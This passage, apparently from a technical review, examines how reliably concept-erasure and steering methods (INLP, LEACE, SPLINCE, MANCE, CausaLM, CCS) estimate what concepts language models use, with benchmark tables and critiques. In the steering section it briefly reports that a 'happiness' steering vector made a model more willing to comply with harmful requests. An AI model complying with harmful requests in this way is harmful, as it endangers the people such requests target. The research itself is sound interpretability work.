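For each dataset, the experiments varied how often the two labels agree, from half of the examples (no correlation) towards all of them. The initial classifiers were trained only on examples with a single value of the concept, so they did not use it and erasing it should have done nothing. On the synthetic sentences, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to 50%, the level of random guessing, at every strength of correlation, and did so faster when the correlation was stronger. The same happened on MultiNLI at every strength except zero. On the two Twitter datasets, erasure reduced accuracy to below 60% when the labels were correlated.

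Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. On the synthetic data, the researchers could change a sentence's length directly and measure the effect on the prediction. When the labels agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to fall at the seventh pass. By then, the erasure had made a clean classifier depend on the concept, and changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, far more than in the original classifier.

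For real text, where nobody can change only the concept, they propose a spuriousness score:

ψ = |1 − (accuracy on the minority group) / (a clean classifier's accuracy on the same group)|

The minority group contains the examples that break the usual pairing, such as contradictions without a negation word. If a clean classifier gets 80% of them right and the classifier under test gets 60%, the score is 0.25. On the synthetic data, the score correlated at 0.83 with the direct measure based on changing sentence length. By this score, adversarial removal reduced reliance on negation words in MultiNLI, but much of it remained. On the two Twitter datasets, removal made no significant difference.

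Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing can make a model appear to use a concept when it doesn't. Mean projection and LEACE avoid the flaw their proofs identify, since neither method trains a probe. They also propose testing whether a removal method makes a classifier use a concept it previously ignored. LEACE fails this test too in the two-number example, because the edit changes the score from Z to Z − 0.8C.

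### Part of speech, measured again

Better erasure methods have shrunk the effects that researchers attribute to grammar. Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT, erasing part of speech from one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and a probe could still detect some of the concept, while LEACE removed 17 and left nothing a linear probe could detect. The two methods also gave different results for where the concept matters. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

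They then erased part of speech from every layer of larger models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. It edits the first layer, runs the model to the second, fits a new edit to the activations there, and so on. As a control, they deleted a random subspace of the same size at each layer. They also ran spectral attribute removal (SAL), an earlier method that deletes the directions that covary most with the concept but ignores correlations among the activation's coordinates. The table shows how many bits the models needed to encode each byte of text, where fewer is better.

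| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
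| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing part of speech with either LEACE or SAL did a great deal of harm to language modeling, while random deletion had almost no effect. In LLaMA 7B, the erasure raised loss by 1.04 bits per byte with LEACE and 2.55 with SAL. Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference to SAL's damage to other useful features, and say that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the causal effect of part of speech.

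The same reasoning applies to LEACE. The last column gives the performance of a predictor that uses only token frequency, not context. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models perform worse than this predictor. Erasing part of speech shouldn't remove a model's information about which words are common, so some of the damage probably has another source, such as later layers receiving activations unlike those in training. The random control can't detect confounding either. It shows that deleting a subspace of that size is harmless in itself, but a random subspace is as unlikely to contain the correlates of part of speech as part of speech itself.

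In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Alicja Dobrzeniecka, Antske Fokkens and Pia Sommerauer reran the original BERT experiments with three erasers. They covered three of the six original properties because the data for the others was no longer available. The table gives the model's accuracy (%) after each erasure and after the same number of random projections. The unedited model's accuracy was again about 94%.

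| Property erased | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech (fine) | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, random projections did more damage than the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses those properties. For dependency, INLP applied 779 projections to an activation of 768 numbers, whereas mean projection and LEACE needed 41 each. These two newer methods damaged the model more than random projections did for all three properties.

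The size of the effect still depends on the erasure method. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 17 points with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE, each measured against its own random control. All three methods erased the same concept from the same model, so the differences must come from what else each one removed. The results by word type support this. All three methods made BERT much worse at predicting determiners and conjunctions, but only INLP also made it worse at predicting verbs and particles. These are single runs on one old model, and the comparison between methods is more informative than any individual figure.

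Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also ran the last check in amnesic probing, adding the correct labels back to the edited activations. Accuracy for dependency reached 87% after INLP and almost 97% after mean projection and LEACE. They take this as evidence that the latter two methods removed little besides the concept, but the two-number example shows why it may not be. After LEACE, the activation contains Z − 0.8C. If a researcher adds the label C back, an output layer trained on both numbers can compute (Z − 0.8C) + 0.8C = Z and recover the original score exactly. Formality would therefore pass this check perfectly even though its true effect is zero. It would probably pass the random control too, because a random deletion would barely change Z in an activation with hundreds of other numbers.

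### Protecting one chosen concept

If erasure harms correlated concepts, a researcher can try to name the one that matters and protect it. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, do this with a method called SPLINCE. It looks for a matrix P that changes centred activations as little as possible under two conditions:

PΣ_hC = 0 and PΣ_hY = Σ_hY

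The first condition is LEACE's and removes the covariance with the concept C. The second keeps the covariance with a chosen task or concept Y exactly as it was. The solution is

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW

W is again the whitening matrix. The columns of U span the directions that have no covariance with C after whitening. The columns of V span the directions that covary with Y and those that covary with neither C nor Y. P removes the directions that covary with C and projects everything else onto the span of V, obliquely if necessary, to preserve the directions that covary with Y.

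Protecting the other concept matters most when the two concepts overlap heavily. Holstege and colleagues built a set of biographies in which 90% of the men were professors and 90% of the women were not, then erased gender from BERT's representations of them. LEACE kept only 7% of the squared covariance with profession and SAL kept 0.1%, whereas SPLINCE keeps all of it by design. In the two-number example, where the overlap is also 90%, LEACE keeps a similar 8% of the squared covariance with topic.

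The choice between SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE provably makes no difference if someone retrains a linear output layer afterwards without regularisation. All three delete the same directions and differ only in where they map the rest of the representation, and retraining can compensate for that. A causal experiment has to keep the rest of the model frozen, so the choice does matter there.

Their test on language models used prompts such as "The plumber wanted that". Each profession has a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The researchers erased the stereotype and tried to protect the factual gender. They then estimated how many times the odds of "he" over "she" multiply when either score rises by one unit. For stereotypes, the figure fell from between 3.6 and 4.0 to between 0.8 and 0.9 with every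 method. For factual gender, the results were:

| Model | No edit | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

This is a good result for someone who wants a less stereotyped model, since SPLINCE preserves more of the reliance on factual gender than the other methods. SPLINCE works less well as a causal intervention, which should leave the control concept's influence unchanged. In both Llama 2 models, SPLINCE overshoots the original figure by more than half, and LEACE ends up closer to it. When the researchers edited the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B instead of one, the figure rose to 78.2 with SPLINCE and 26.1 with LEACE.

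Preserving covariance is therefore not enough for a causal estimate. In the two-number example, if SPLINCE erases formality and protects topic, the centred topic coordinate becomes (Z − 0.8C)/0.36. Its covariance with topic is unchanged, but the score for "plaintiff" shifts by 0.22 on 90% of the texts and by 2.0 on the other 10%. The score for an informal legal text rises from 1 to 3. The average for formal texts still falls from 0.9 to 0.5, as it must after any perfect linear erasure. The divisor 0.36 is 1 minus the squared correlation, so the edit stretches the activations more when the concepts are more strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.95, it multiplies what is left after the subtraction by about ten. At a correlation of 1, where positivity fails, no such projection exists.

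Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLINCE can distort activations and sometimes fails in middle layers, and they have no theory of when preserving covariance helps. The method also protects only the concepts that the researcher thought to label.

### Erasing what linear methods miss

Later layers of a language model are not linear, so they may be able to use traces of a concept that LEACE leaves behind. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured these traces in 13 open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They erased sycophancy, gender or safety from the middle layer and trained a small neural network to find the concept again. After LEACE, the network was still about 19 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, averaged over combinations of model and concept. After INLP, it was about 15 points more accurate.

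Their own method, MANCE, also trains a neural network to predict the concept, then moves each activation in the direction that most weakens the prediction. To make the movement resemble natural variation, it finds the nearest activations from unedited texts, computes the main directions in which they differ from one another, and keeps only the part of the movement along those directions. It also limits each step to a fraction of the distance to those neighbours. The idea is that an activation that stays among natural ones will keep more of its other content.

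Avitan and colleagues limited how much accuracy a probe for one control concept could lose under each method. With a limit of one point, running MANCE after LEACE reduced the remaining trace of the target concept from 19 points to 1.5. A version of MANCE without the restriction to natural directions left more of the target concept and exceeded the limit in many more cases, which supports using the restriction.

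Gender was the hardest concept to erase, because its control was profession and the two are strongly correlated. The best version of MANCE reduced accuracy on gender to chance in 3 of the 13 models when accuracy on profession could fall by up to one point, and in 12 when it could fall by up to five. The strongest earlier nonlinear method did not reach chance in any model under either limit.

This improves erasure considerably, but removing a concept still conflicts with keeping its correlates. If profession is still readable and most nurses are women, gender can be guessed from profession at better than chance. So when a probe's accuracy on gender falls to chance while profession stays almost intact, the probe may have missed gender information that is still there. Avitan and colleagues likewise describe their figures as measurements under a fixed probe procedure, not as guarantees.

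Avitan and colleagues' measure of damage is also limited for causal work, because a probe's accuracy can stay the same while the model's output changes. In the two-number example, a probe that classifies a text as legal when its score is above 0.5 is right about every text before and after LEACE. The measure therefore shows no damage to topic, even though the edit moved the score for "plaintiff" by 0.4 on every text. It also covers only the control concepts they labeled, and they note that other information in the activations may have changed too.

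## How wrong are the estimates when the true effect is known?

Correlated concepts can distort a steering vector or an erasure, but the mathematics doesn't settle how large the errors are in practice. To measure them, researchers need a case in which they already know the true effect. With a text classifier they can find it without editing any activations. They write two versions of a text that differ only in the concept, run both through the same classifier, and subtract:

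effect on one text = f(text with C = c′) − f(text with C = c)

Here f gives the classifier's probability for each possible label. Averaging over many pairs gives the average treatment effect of the concept on the classifier. Researchers can then apply an estimation method to ordinary, unpaired texts and compare the resulting estimate with the average from the pairs.

The true effect here is a concept's effect on one classifier's output, which may differ from its effect in the world. If a classifier has learned to judge people's moods by their race, the true effect of race is large, and a good method should find it. The figure for the true effect may also be inaccurate, because the pairs used to calculate it may differ in more than the concept.

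### How CausaLM estimates an effect

Feder and colleagues built pairs of this kind to test CausaLM, a method that needs only unpaired texts. CausaLM starts from a causal graph. In their gender experiment, the graph has arrows from gender, race, emotion and place to the text, and it allows for a hidden common cause of gender and race. Gender is the treated concept, whose effect they want to estimate, and race is the control concept.

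They then train BERT further on four tasks at once. Two are BERT's original tasks, filling in masked words and judging whether one sentence follows another. The third is to predict the control concept, which keeps information about it in the activations. The fourth is to predict the treated concept, but with the sign reversed:

loss = L(masked words) + L(next sentence) + L(control concept) − λ·L(treated concept)

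The last term, adversarial removal, trains BERT to prevent a small classifier from predicting the treated concept. The weight λ sets the strength of this term. If training succeeds, the new encoder still represents race but no longer represents gender.

Feder and colleagues train one mood classifier on the original BERT and another on the changed one, and run both on the same test texts. For each text, they add up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the original classifier gives three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect on that text is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. Their estimate, the textual representation-based average treatment effect (TReATE), is the average effect over all test texts.

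They had pairs for three concepts. For adjectives, they took product and film reviews and deleted every adjective, so that "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". For gender and race, they generated 33,738 sentences from 42 templates and swapped the names and pronouns. In "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", they changed the gender by replacing Sara with Dan and "she" with "he", and changed the race that the name suggests by replacing Sara with Nia.

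Each dataset came in three versions that differed in how strongly the concept correlated with the label. For adjectives, the researchers raised the correlation first by dropping the negative reviews with the most adjectives, then by also dropping the positive reviews with the fewest. For gender and race, they changed how often each group of names appeared with each mood. The table also includes the erasure method INLP and a plain comparison of the classifier's average output on texts with and without the concept.

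| Concept | Correlation with label | True effect | CausaLM | INLP | Plain comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.056 | 0.397 | 0.385 | – | 0.010 |
| Adjectives | 0.400 | 0.376 | 0.351 | – | 0.094 |
| Adjectives | 0.760 | 0.634 | 0.603 | – | 0.126 |
| Gender | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.020 |
| Gender | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 | 0.076 |
| Gender | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 | 0.057 |
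| Race | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.080 |
| Race | 0.069 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 | 0.044 |
| Race | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 | 0.190 |

CausaLM's estimates are all within 0.039 of the true effects. They also capture the increase in the effect of race, from almost zero to 0.345, when race predicts mood in the training data. But errors of this size can be large relative to small effects. In the balanced data, the estimate for gender is 45% too high, and the estimate for race is more than three times the true effect.

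Part of this excess probably arises because TReATE adds up absolute differences, which can't cancel out. The two classifiers are separately trained networks on different encoders, so they would disagree a little even if the concept had no effect. Feder and colleagues describe a suitable control, a BERT that gets the same extra training without the tasks for the treated and control concepts, but they report no effect estimate for it.

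The match for gender and race is also hard to interpret, because CausaLM erases a concept while the pairs switch it. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives "joy" a probability of 0.6 for a woman's name and 0.5 for a man's. Switching the name changes the two labels' probabilities by 0.2 in total. A classifier without any information about gender might give "joy" 0.55 for both names, a total change of only 0.1. Perfect erasure would then produce about half the true figure in the table, but CausaLM's estimates for gender are more than twice that. Two errors may be partly cancelling each other. Feder and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between erasing and switching as a limitation. It doesn't arise for adjectives, where the pairs delete the concept, so the adjective results are the best evidence for the method.

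### Why the plain comparison looks so bad

For adjectives in the balanced data, the plain comparison gives 0.01, while the true effect is 0.397. Much of this gap could come from how the two numbers are calculated rather than from confounding. The true effect is the average of the absolute change in each text, whereas the plain comparison is the absolute difference between the average outputs.

Suppose adjectives make positive reviews look more positive and negative reviews more negative. Deleting them lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.7 in one review and raises it from 0.1 to 0.3 in another. The absolute changes for the two labels add up to 0.4 in each review, so the average effect is 0.4. But the average probability of "positive" is 0.5 both with and without adjectives, so comparing the averages gives an effect of zero, even though there is no confounder.

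The balanced gender data support this reading. The researchers chose the names in those data at random, so a plain comparison has almost no confounding. It still estimates the effect as 0.020, when the true effect is 0.086. For race in the balanced data, it estimates 0.080 when the true effect is 0.014, but 0.080 lies outside the confidence interval printed beside it, so it may be a misprint. The table is therefore weak evidence about how much confounding distorts plain comparisons.

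### Does the missing control concept explain INLP's errors?

INLP's estimates are much too high in all six tests. For race in the balanced data, INLP gives 0.591, about 42 times the true effect. Feder and colleagues suggest this may be because INLP doesn't preserve information about control concepts. That would fit the theory of erasure, in which deleting a concept also removes whatever is correlated with it.

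The results fit this explanation poorly. With random names, gender is nearly uncorrelated with mood and should be nearly uncorrelated with race, so erasing gender should remove little else. Yet the estimate is still 0.227 too high. If the error came from erasing correlated concepts too, it should grow with the correlation. For gender, the error is almost constant across the three versions, at 0.227, 0.218 and 0.227. For race, it is 0.577, 0.594 and 0.305, so it is smallest when the correlation is strongest.

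A difference in the set-up may also explain this. The mood classifiers on the original BERT and on CausaLM's encoder use a fully connected layer that reads the activations of all tokens. INLP needs a single vector per text, so the researchers gave it only the activation of the special token that BERT puts at the start, and classified the result with logistic regression. If the unedited predictions came from the larger classifier, the INLP estimate includes every disagreement between the two classifiers, even those unrelated to gender or race. If they came from a logistic regression on the unedited vector, the true effect in the table is for a different classifier and shouldn't be compared with the INLP estimate.

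To separate these causes, we would need to know how much the logistic regression's predictions change when INLP edits its input and how much they change between the paired texts. Feder and colleagues report neither. INLP may well have damaged other information too, but the table does not show how much.

### Checks for concepts without pairs

For some concepts, the pairs are hard to write. Removing the topic of a review, for example, would mean rewriting the whole text. In such cases, Feder and colleagues recommend testing the encoder. A new classifier should predict the treated concept poorly and the control concept as well as before. In their experiments, accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 points.

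Further checks tested whether the estimates made sense. In the most strongly correlated data, the estimated effect of a film topic was 0.605 on film reviews but only 0.267 on reviews of kitchen appliances. Protecting a second control topic changed the estimate for film reviews from 0.207 to 0.190 in the balanced data and from 0.605 to 0.607 in the most correlated data. Checks like these can expose a failed intervention, but they can't detect a confounder that the researcher left out of the causal graph.

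### Pairs written by people

Deleting adjectives can leave ungrammatical sentences, and template sentences are unlike most real text. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses more natural pairs, written by paid workers. The workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. In each edit, they tried to make one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned while keeping everything else the same. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the aspect had the intended value.

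The researchers then trained BERT to predict a rating from one to five stars. Changing the food from bad to good raised BERT's predictions by 1.90 stars on average and people's ratings by 1.84. The same change in service raised them by 1.42 and 0.98, so service affects BERT's predictions more than it affects people's ratings. An estimator of the effect on BERT should recover 1.42 for service, even though the effect on people's ratings is 0.98.

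CEBaB tests each method's estimates for individual reviews, which are harder to get right than an average. The table gives three kinds of error for the BERT classifier. Overall error is the distance between the estimated and true changes in the label probabilities. Errors in direction and size each compare only that aspect of the two changes.

| Method | Overall error | Error in direction | Error in size |
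|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Plain comparison | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Regression on all four aspects | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Matched review | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

CausaLM does worse than the plain comparison on all three measures and estimates the size of effects no better than a random guess. INLP, which protects no control concept, has lower errors than CausaLM on two of the three measures. The order varies between models, and with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, INLP's directions are no better than random while CausaLM's are somewhat better. Protecting a control concept gives no consistent advantage here.

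These results don't simply overturn the earlier ones. CausaLM and INLP can estimate only the effect of removing a concept, so they produce the same estimate whether a review's description of the food changes from good to bad or is left out. CEBaB tests both changes. Abraham and colleagues also gave the removal task a weight of 0.1, while Feder and colleagues had used 1, and the lower weight may have left more of the concept in place.

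The matched review is the simplest method in the table and has the smallest error in size. Suppose a review praises the food and criticises the service, and we want to know what BERT would predict if the food were bad. The method finds another real review with bad food, bad service and the same labels for ambiance and noise, then takes the difference between BERT's outputs for the two reviews. This is a form of back-door adjustment because the reviews agree on the other three aspects. Similarly, the regression learns to predict BERT's output from the four labels and then changes one of them.

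Both methods have an advantage over the edits because they use the direction of the change and labels for every aspect, predicted from the text by separate classifiers. So the comparison shows that a researcher who can label the likely confounders may get better estimates from unedited runs than from erasure, but it doesn't prove that editing activations is a bad idea in itself.

The human-written pairs also contain errors. In one pair that should differ only in whether the ambiance is bad or unmentioned, one text says the writers "hated" their afternoon at the restaurant and the other says they "loved" it. People rated the first text one star and the second five. The edit changed the verdict on the whole visit, but the benchmark counts the full four-star difference as an effect of ambiance. For 176 edits, there are two versions of the same change to the same review. Most of these versions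 differ by at most one star in their final rating, but one star is more than the average effect of changing the restaurant's noise level from bad to good, which is 0.72 stars.

### Counterfactuals from language models

By 2023, language models could write the edited texts. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, prompted a model to change one concept in a text while holding the confounding concepts fixed. They estimated the concept's effect as the difference between the classifier's outputs on the original and edited texts. They also developed a faster method that trains an encoder to place each text close to its generated counterfactuals, then uses the encoder to find real texts that can serve as matches. Matching was up to 1,000 times faster than generating a new text for every question.

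The generated counterfactuals gave better estimates than matching on CEBaB, but worse ones on *LIBERTy*, a newer benchmark by Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026). Toker and colleagues suspected that CEBaB favors methods that edit like a person, because people wrote its reference texts. To compute each counterfactual directly, they defined the process that produces LIBERTy's texts.

The researchers generate the data from a causal model with explicit equations. In the dataset on job applications, for example, gender affects education and work experience, which in turn affect the applicant's quality. The model draws a value for every concept, and GPT-4o writes a personal statement from those values, an invented persona and a template based on real statements. To make the counterfactual, the researchers keep the persona, the template and all the recorded random values, set one concept to a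 new value, recompute every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again. GPT-4o always picks its most likely next word, so this step adds no randomness. Changing an applicant's gender can therefore also change their education in the text, and the resulting effect includes both changes.

In the other two datasets, a classifier predicts workplace violence from interviews with nurses and a disease from forum posts about symptoms. Each of the three causal graphs has at least eight concepts, and the texts average more than 300 words. Toker and colleagues tested the estimators on three smaller models they had trained for the tasks and on two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o, which they only prompted.

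The table gives the average of the same three kinds of error as in CEBaB. It also gives an ordering score, the share of cases in which the method correctly judges which of two changes to a text raises a label's probability more. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.5. LEACE appears only for the disease data, where erasing a concept clearly means that the patient doesn't have the symptom. The LEACE figures leave out GPT-4o, whose activations aren't public.

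| Method | Error, all data | Ordering, all data | Error, disease data | Ordering, disease data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
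| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| LEACE | – | – | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Every kind of matching beats both erasure and generated counterfactuals. On the disease data, LEACE and the generated counterfactuals rank the effects of symptoms worse than guessing would. According to Toker and colleagues, generated counterfactuals fail because models make small edits based on their own associations between concepts, and these associations don't match the process that produced the data.

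That explanation is plausible, but the benchmark also favours matching. GPT-4o wrote the candidate texts by the same process as the reference counterfactuals, so a good match is likely to exist. In real data, the combination a researcher needs may be rare or missing, which is again the positivity problem. The best method's lead also varies with the model it explains. The method's error is 0.16 for DeBERTa, an encoder similar to the one that does the matching, and 0.48 for GPT-4o.

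Errors of this size can change the conclusion of an audit. The three concepts with the largest true effects on GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants are work experience, education and race. The best matching method correctly identifies the first two but has age in place of race, while the generated counterfactuals have socioeconomic status there. Someone relying on either list would not learn that race is among the strongest influences on the ratings.

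Toker and colleagues report that the two prompted models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o, respond less to race, gender and age than the trained models do, and suggest that safety training is the reason. Another possible reason is that the prompted models never trained on the invented data, so they had no chance to learn its links between demographics and outcomes. Most of the figures show these weaker responses, but in the nurse interviews GPT-4o responds more strongly to race than any of the other four models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these benchmarks don't establish how large the errors are for newer models.

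### When logic fixes the answer

Some tasks make paired texts unnecessary because the rules of the task determine which features matter. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) used simple inferences in which one noun phrase replaces another. For example, "I saw a poodle" implies "I saw a dog". Negation reverses the direction, so "I did not see a dog" implies "I did not see a poodle". Whether such an inference is valid depends on the relation between the two phrases (more specific, more general or unrelated) and the monotonicity of the context. A context is upward monotone if the sentence stays true when a more general phrase replaces the original, and downward monotone if it stays true when a more specific one does.

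A model that reasons correctly about these inferences has to use both features, so erasing either one should lower its accuracy, and erasing both should ruin it. Rozanova and colleagues used INLP on the vector that the final classifier receives. The table shows results for two versions of RoBERTa, an improved BERT, with extra training on such inferences. "Both" means the probes learned to predict the combination of the two features, and "answer" means they learned to predict whether the inference is valid.

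| Model | Erased | Probe accuracy (%), before → after | Task accuracy (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, version 1 | Relation | 80.6 → 40.2 | 79.8 → 79.9 |
| RoBERTa, version 1 | Monotonicity | 87.7 → 41.4 | 79.8 → 79.7 |
| RoBERTa, version 1 | Both | 64.5 → 20.5 | 79.8 → 80.1 |
| RoBERTa, version 1 | Answer | 78.1 → 40.6 | 79.8 → 78.2 |
| RoBERTa, version 2 | Relation | 62.7 → 26.2 | 80.0 → 80.2 |
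| RoBERTa, version 2 | Monotonicity | 89.8 → 46.5 | 80.2 → 80.2 |
| RoBERTa, version 2 | Both | 57.6 → 8.1 | 80.1 → 78.4 |
| RoBERTa, version 2 | Answer | 82.8 → 57.9 | 80.2 → 63.7 |

By the usual logic of amnesic probing, neither model uses the relation or the monotonicity. That could be true if the models rely on a shortcut that happens to give the right answers, which Rozanova and colleagues consider unlikely. But a shortcut can't explain the last row for version 1, where erasing information about the answer itself lowered accuracy by less than two points. The final classifier needs that information no matter how the model reaches its answer. Only version 2 lost much accuracy when the researchers erased the answer, although its probe accuracy fell the least. Three other models in the study were right on only 46% to 57% of the inferences before any edit, so we can learn little about the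 method from their results.

INLP overestimated the effects of gender and race in Feder and colleagues' tests, but here it misses effects that must exist. Rozanova and colleagues think INLP removed too little of the feature's information. When a feature has only two or three values, each pass deletes few directions, and the activation may hold the same information in many others. This is possible even though probes couldn't find the feature afterwards, because a trained probe can miss information that is still there, as one did after LEACE in the formality example.

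The final classifier may also use traces that no linear probe can detect. Rozanova and colleagues set this possibility aside on the grounds that the last layer is linear. But Abraham and colleagues describe RoBERTa's standard classification head as a small nonlinear network. If the edited vector passed through such a head, these traces could have kept accuracy high.

The standard control of deleting random directions does not reveal the problem, because deleting a few random directions from these vectors also has no effect on accuracy. The result is therefore the same for a feature that the model depends on and one that it ignores. Rozanova and colleagues then tried the reverse test, which they call mnestic probing, in which they deleted everything except the directions that the probes had found. Accuracy rose quickly, and more steadily than with random directions, as they added directions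 for the answer, for both features together or for the relation. For monotonicity, accuracy did not rise much faster than with random directions.

The reverse test shows that the directions for the relation contain information the classifier can use. This is compatible with the erasure result if other directions also contain that information. The test is also noisy, since as few as three random directions sometimes restored the model's full accuracy. It doesn't address confounding either. As Rozanova and colleagues point out, the directions a probe finds may include correlated features, whether a researcher deletes or keeps those directions.

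## When does a steering vector carry more than its concept?

The tests with known effects mostly examined erasure. Steering can go wrong earlier, when researchers choose the examples that define the direction. A difference of means picks up any feature that is more common in one set of examples than in the other.

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) build a steering vector for medical text. They take the average activation on PubMedQA, a collection of questions about biomedical research, and subtract the average on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses. The collections differ in topic, as intended, but also in how their questions and answers are phrased, so the vector can include style as well. It can also include length, because the averages are taken over tokens and long responses therefore count more than short ones. If the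 texts end in a fixed answer such as "yes" or "no", the vector can include that answer too. Some researchers pair each text with one that should differ only in the concept. Pairing cancels whatever the two texts share, but a difference that recurs in every pair stays in the average.

Hiramatsu and colleagues cite two vectors with side effects. A "happiness" vector made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, and a feature for awareness of gender bias increased age bias. Researchers can't identify the cause from the side effect alone. The examples used to build the happiness vector may also have been agreeable, so that the vector contains agreeableness too. Alternatively, the vector may contain only happiness, and its effect on later layers may make the model comply. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need a case in which they know what else is in the examples.

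### Planting a topic in the examples

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built training data that confounded a concept with a topic. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark with concepts such as "words related to fishing activities and experiences", and sorted the example texts into five topics. They then built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

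A language model gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent English. The score is the harmonic mean of the three. The table compares an ordinary vector with one from the researchers' method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), and with an "oracle" that uses the true topic labels to delete the topic direction. The cosine is 1 if a vector points exactly along the topic direction and 0 if it is at right angles to it.

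| Vector | Score, natural topics | Score, 90% one topic | Cosine with topic, 90% one topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprojected | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| CCS | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Oracle | – | 0.583 | 0 |

A cosine of 0.849 means 72% of the unprojected vector's squared length lies along the topic direction. Since the researchers scale every vector to the same length before adding it, the topic component also makes the concept component smaller. Removing the topic component and rescaling would almost double the length of the remaining part at the same steering strength.

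CCS measures each concept from a common centre instead of from a single set of neutral texts. If μ_t is the average activation for the target concept and μ_G is the average of the means of all the concepts, the unprojected vector is

δ = μ_t − μ_G

For each concept c, the method then computes a scatter matrix S_c, the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over that concept's activations h. It measures how far the activations lie from the common centre in every direction. CCS looks for k perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix W, along which the target's activations lie far from the centre and those of the other concepts lie close to it:

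maximise tr(WᵀAW) subject to WᵀW = I, where A = S_t − (r/m) Σ_c S_c

The sum runs over the m other concepts, and r sets how heavily their scatter counts against a direction. The solution is the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. The steering vector is the part of δ that lies in their span:

v = WWᵀδ

The method doesn't need topic labels, but it does need a suitable r and other concepts whose examples vary in topic. Suppose there are ten concepts, and one topic makes up 90% of the target's examples and 20% of every other concept's. On an axis that is 1 for this topic and 0 otherwise, the target's mean squared distance from the centre is 0.49, compared with 0.16 for the others. The objective therefore rewards the topic direction when r = 1 and penalises it only when r exceeds about 3. Xenos and colleagues tune r and k separately for each concept, keeping the values that steer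 best. On AxBench, fixing them at r = 1 and k = 32 lowered the score by 0.14 to 0.19 points.

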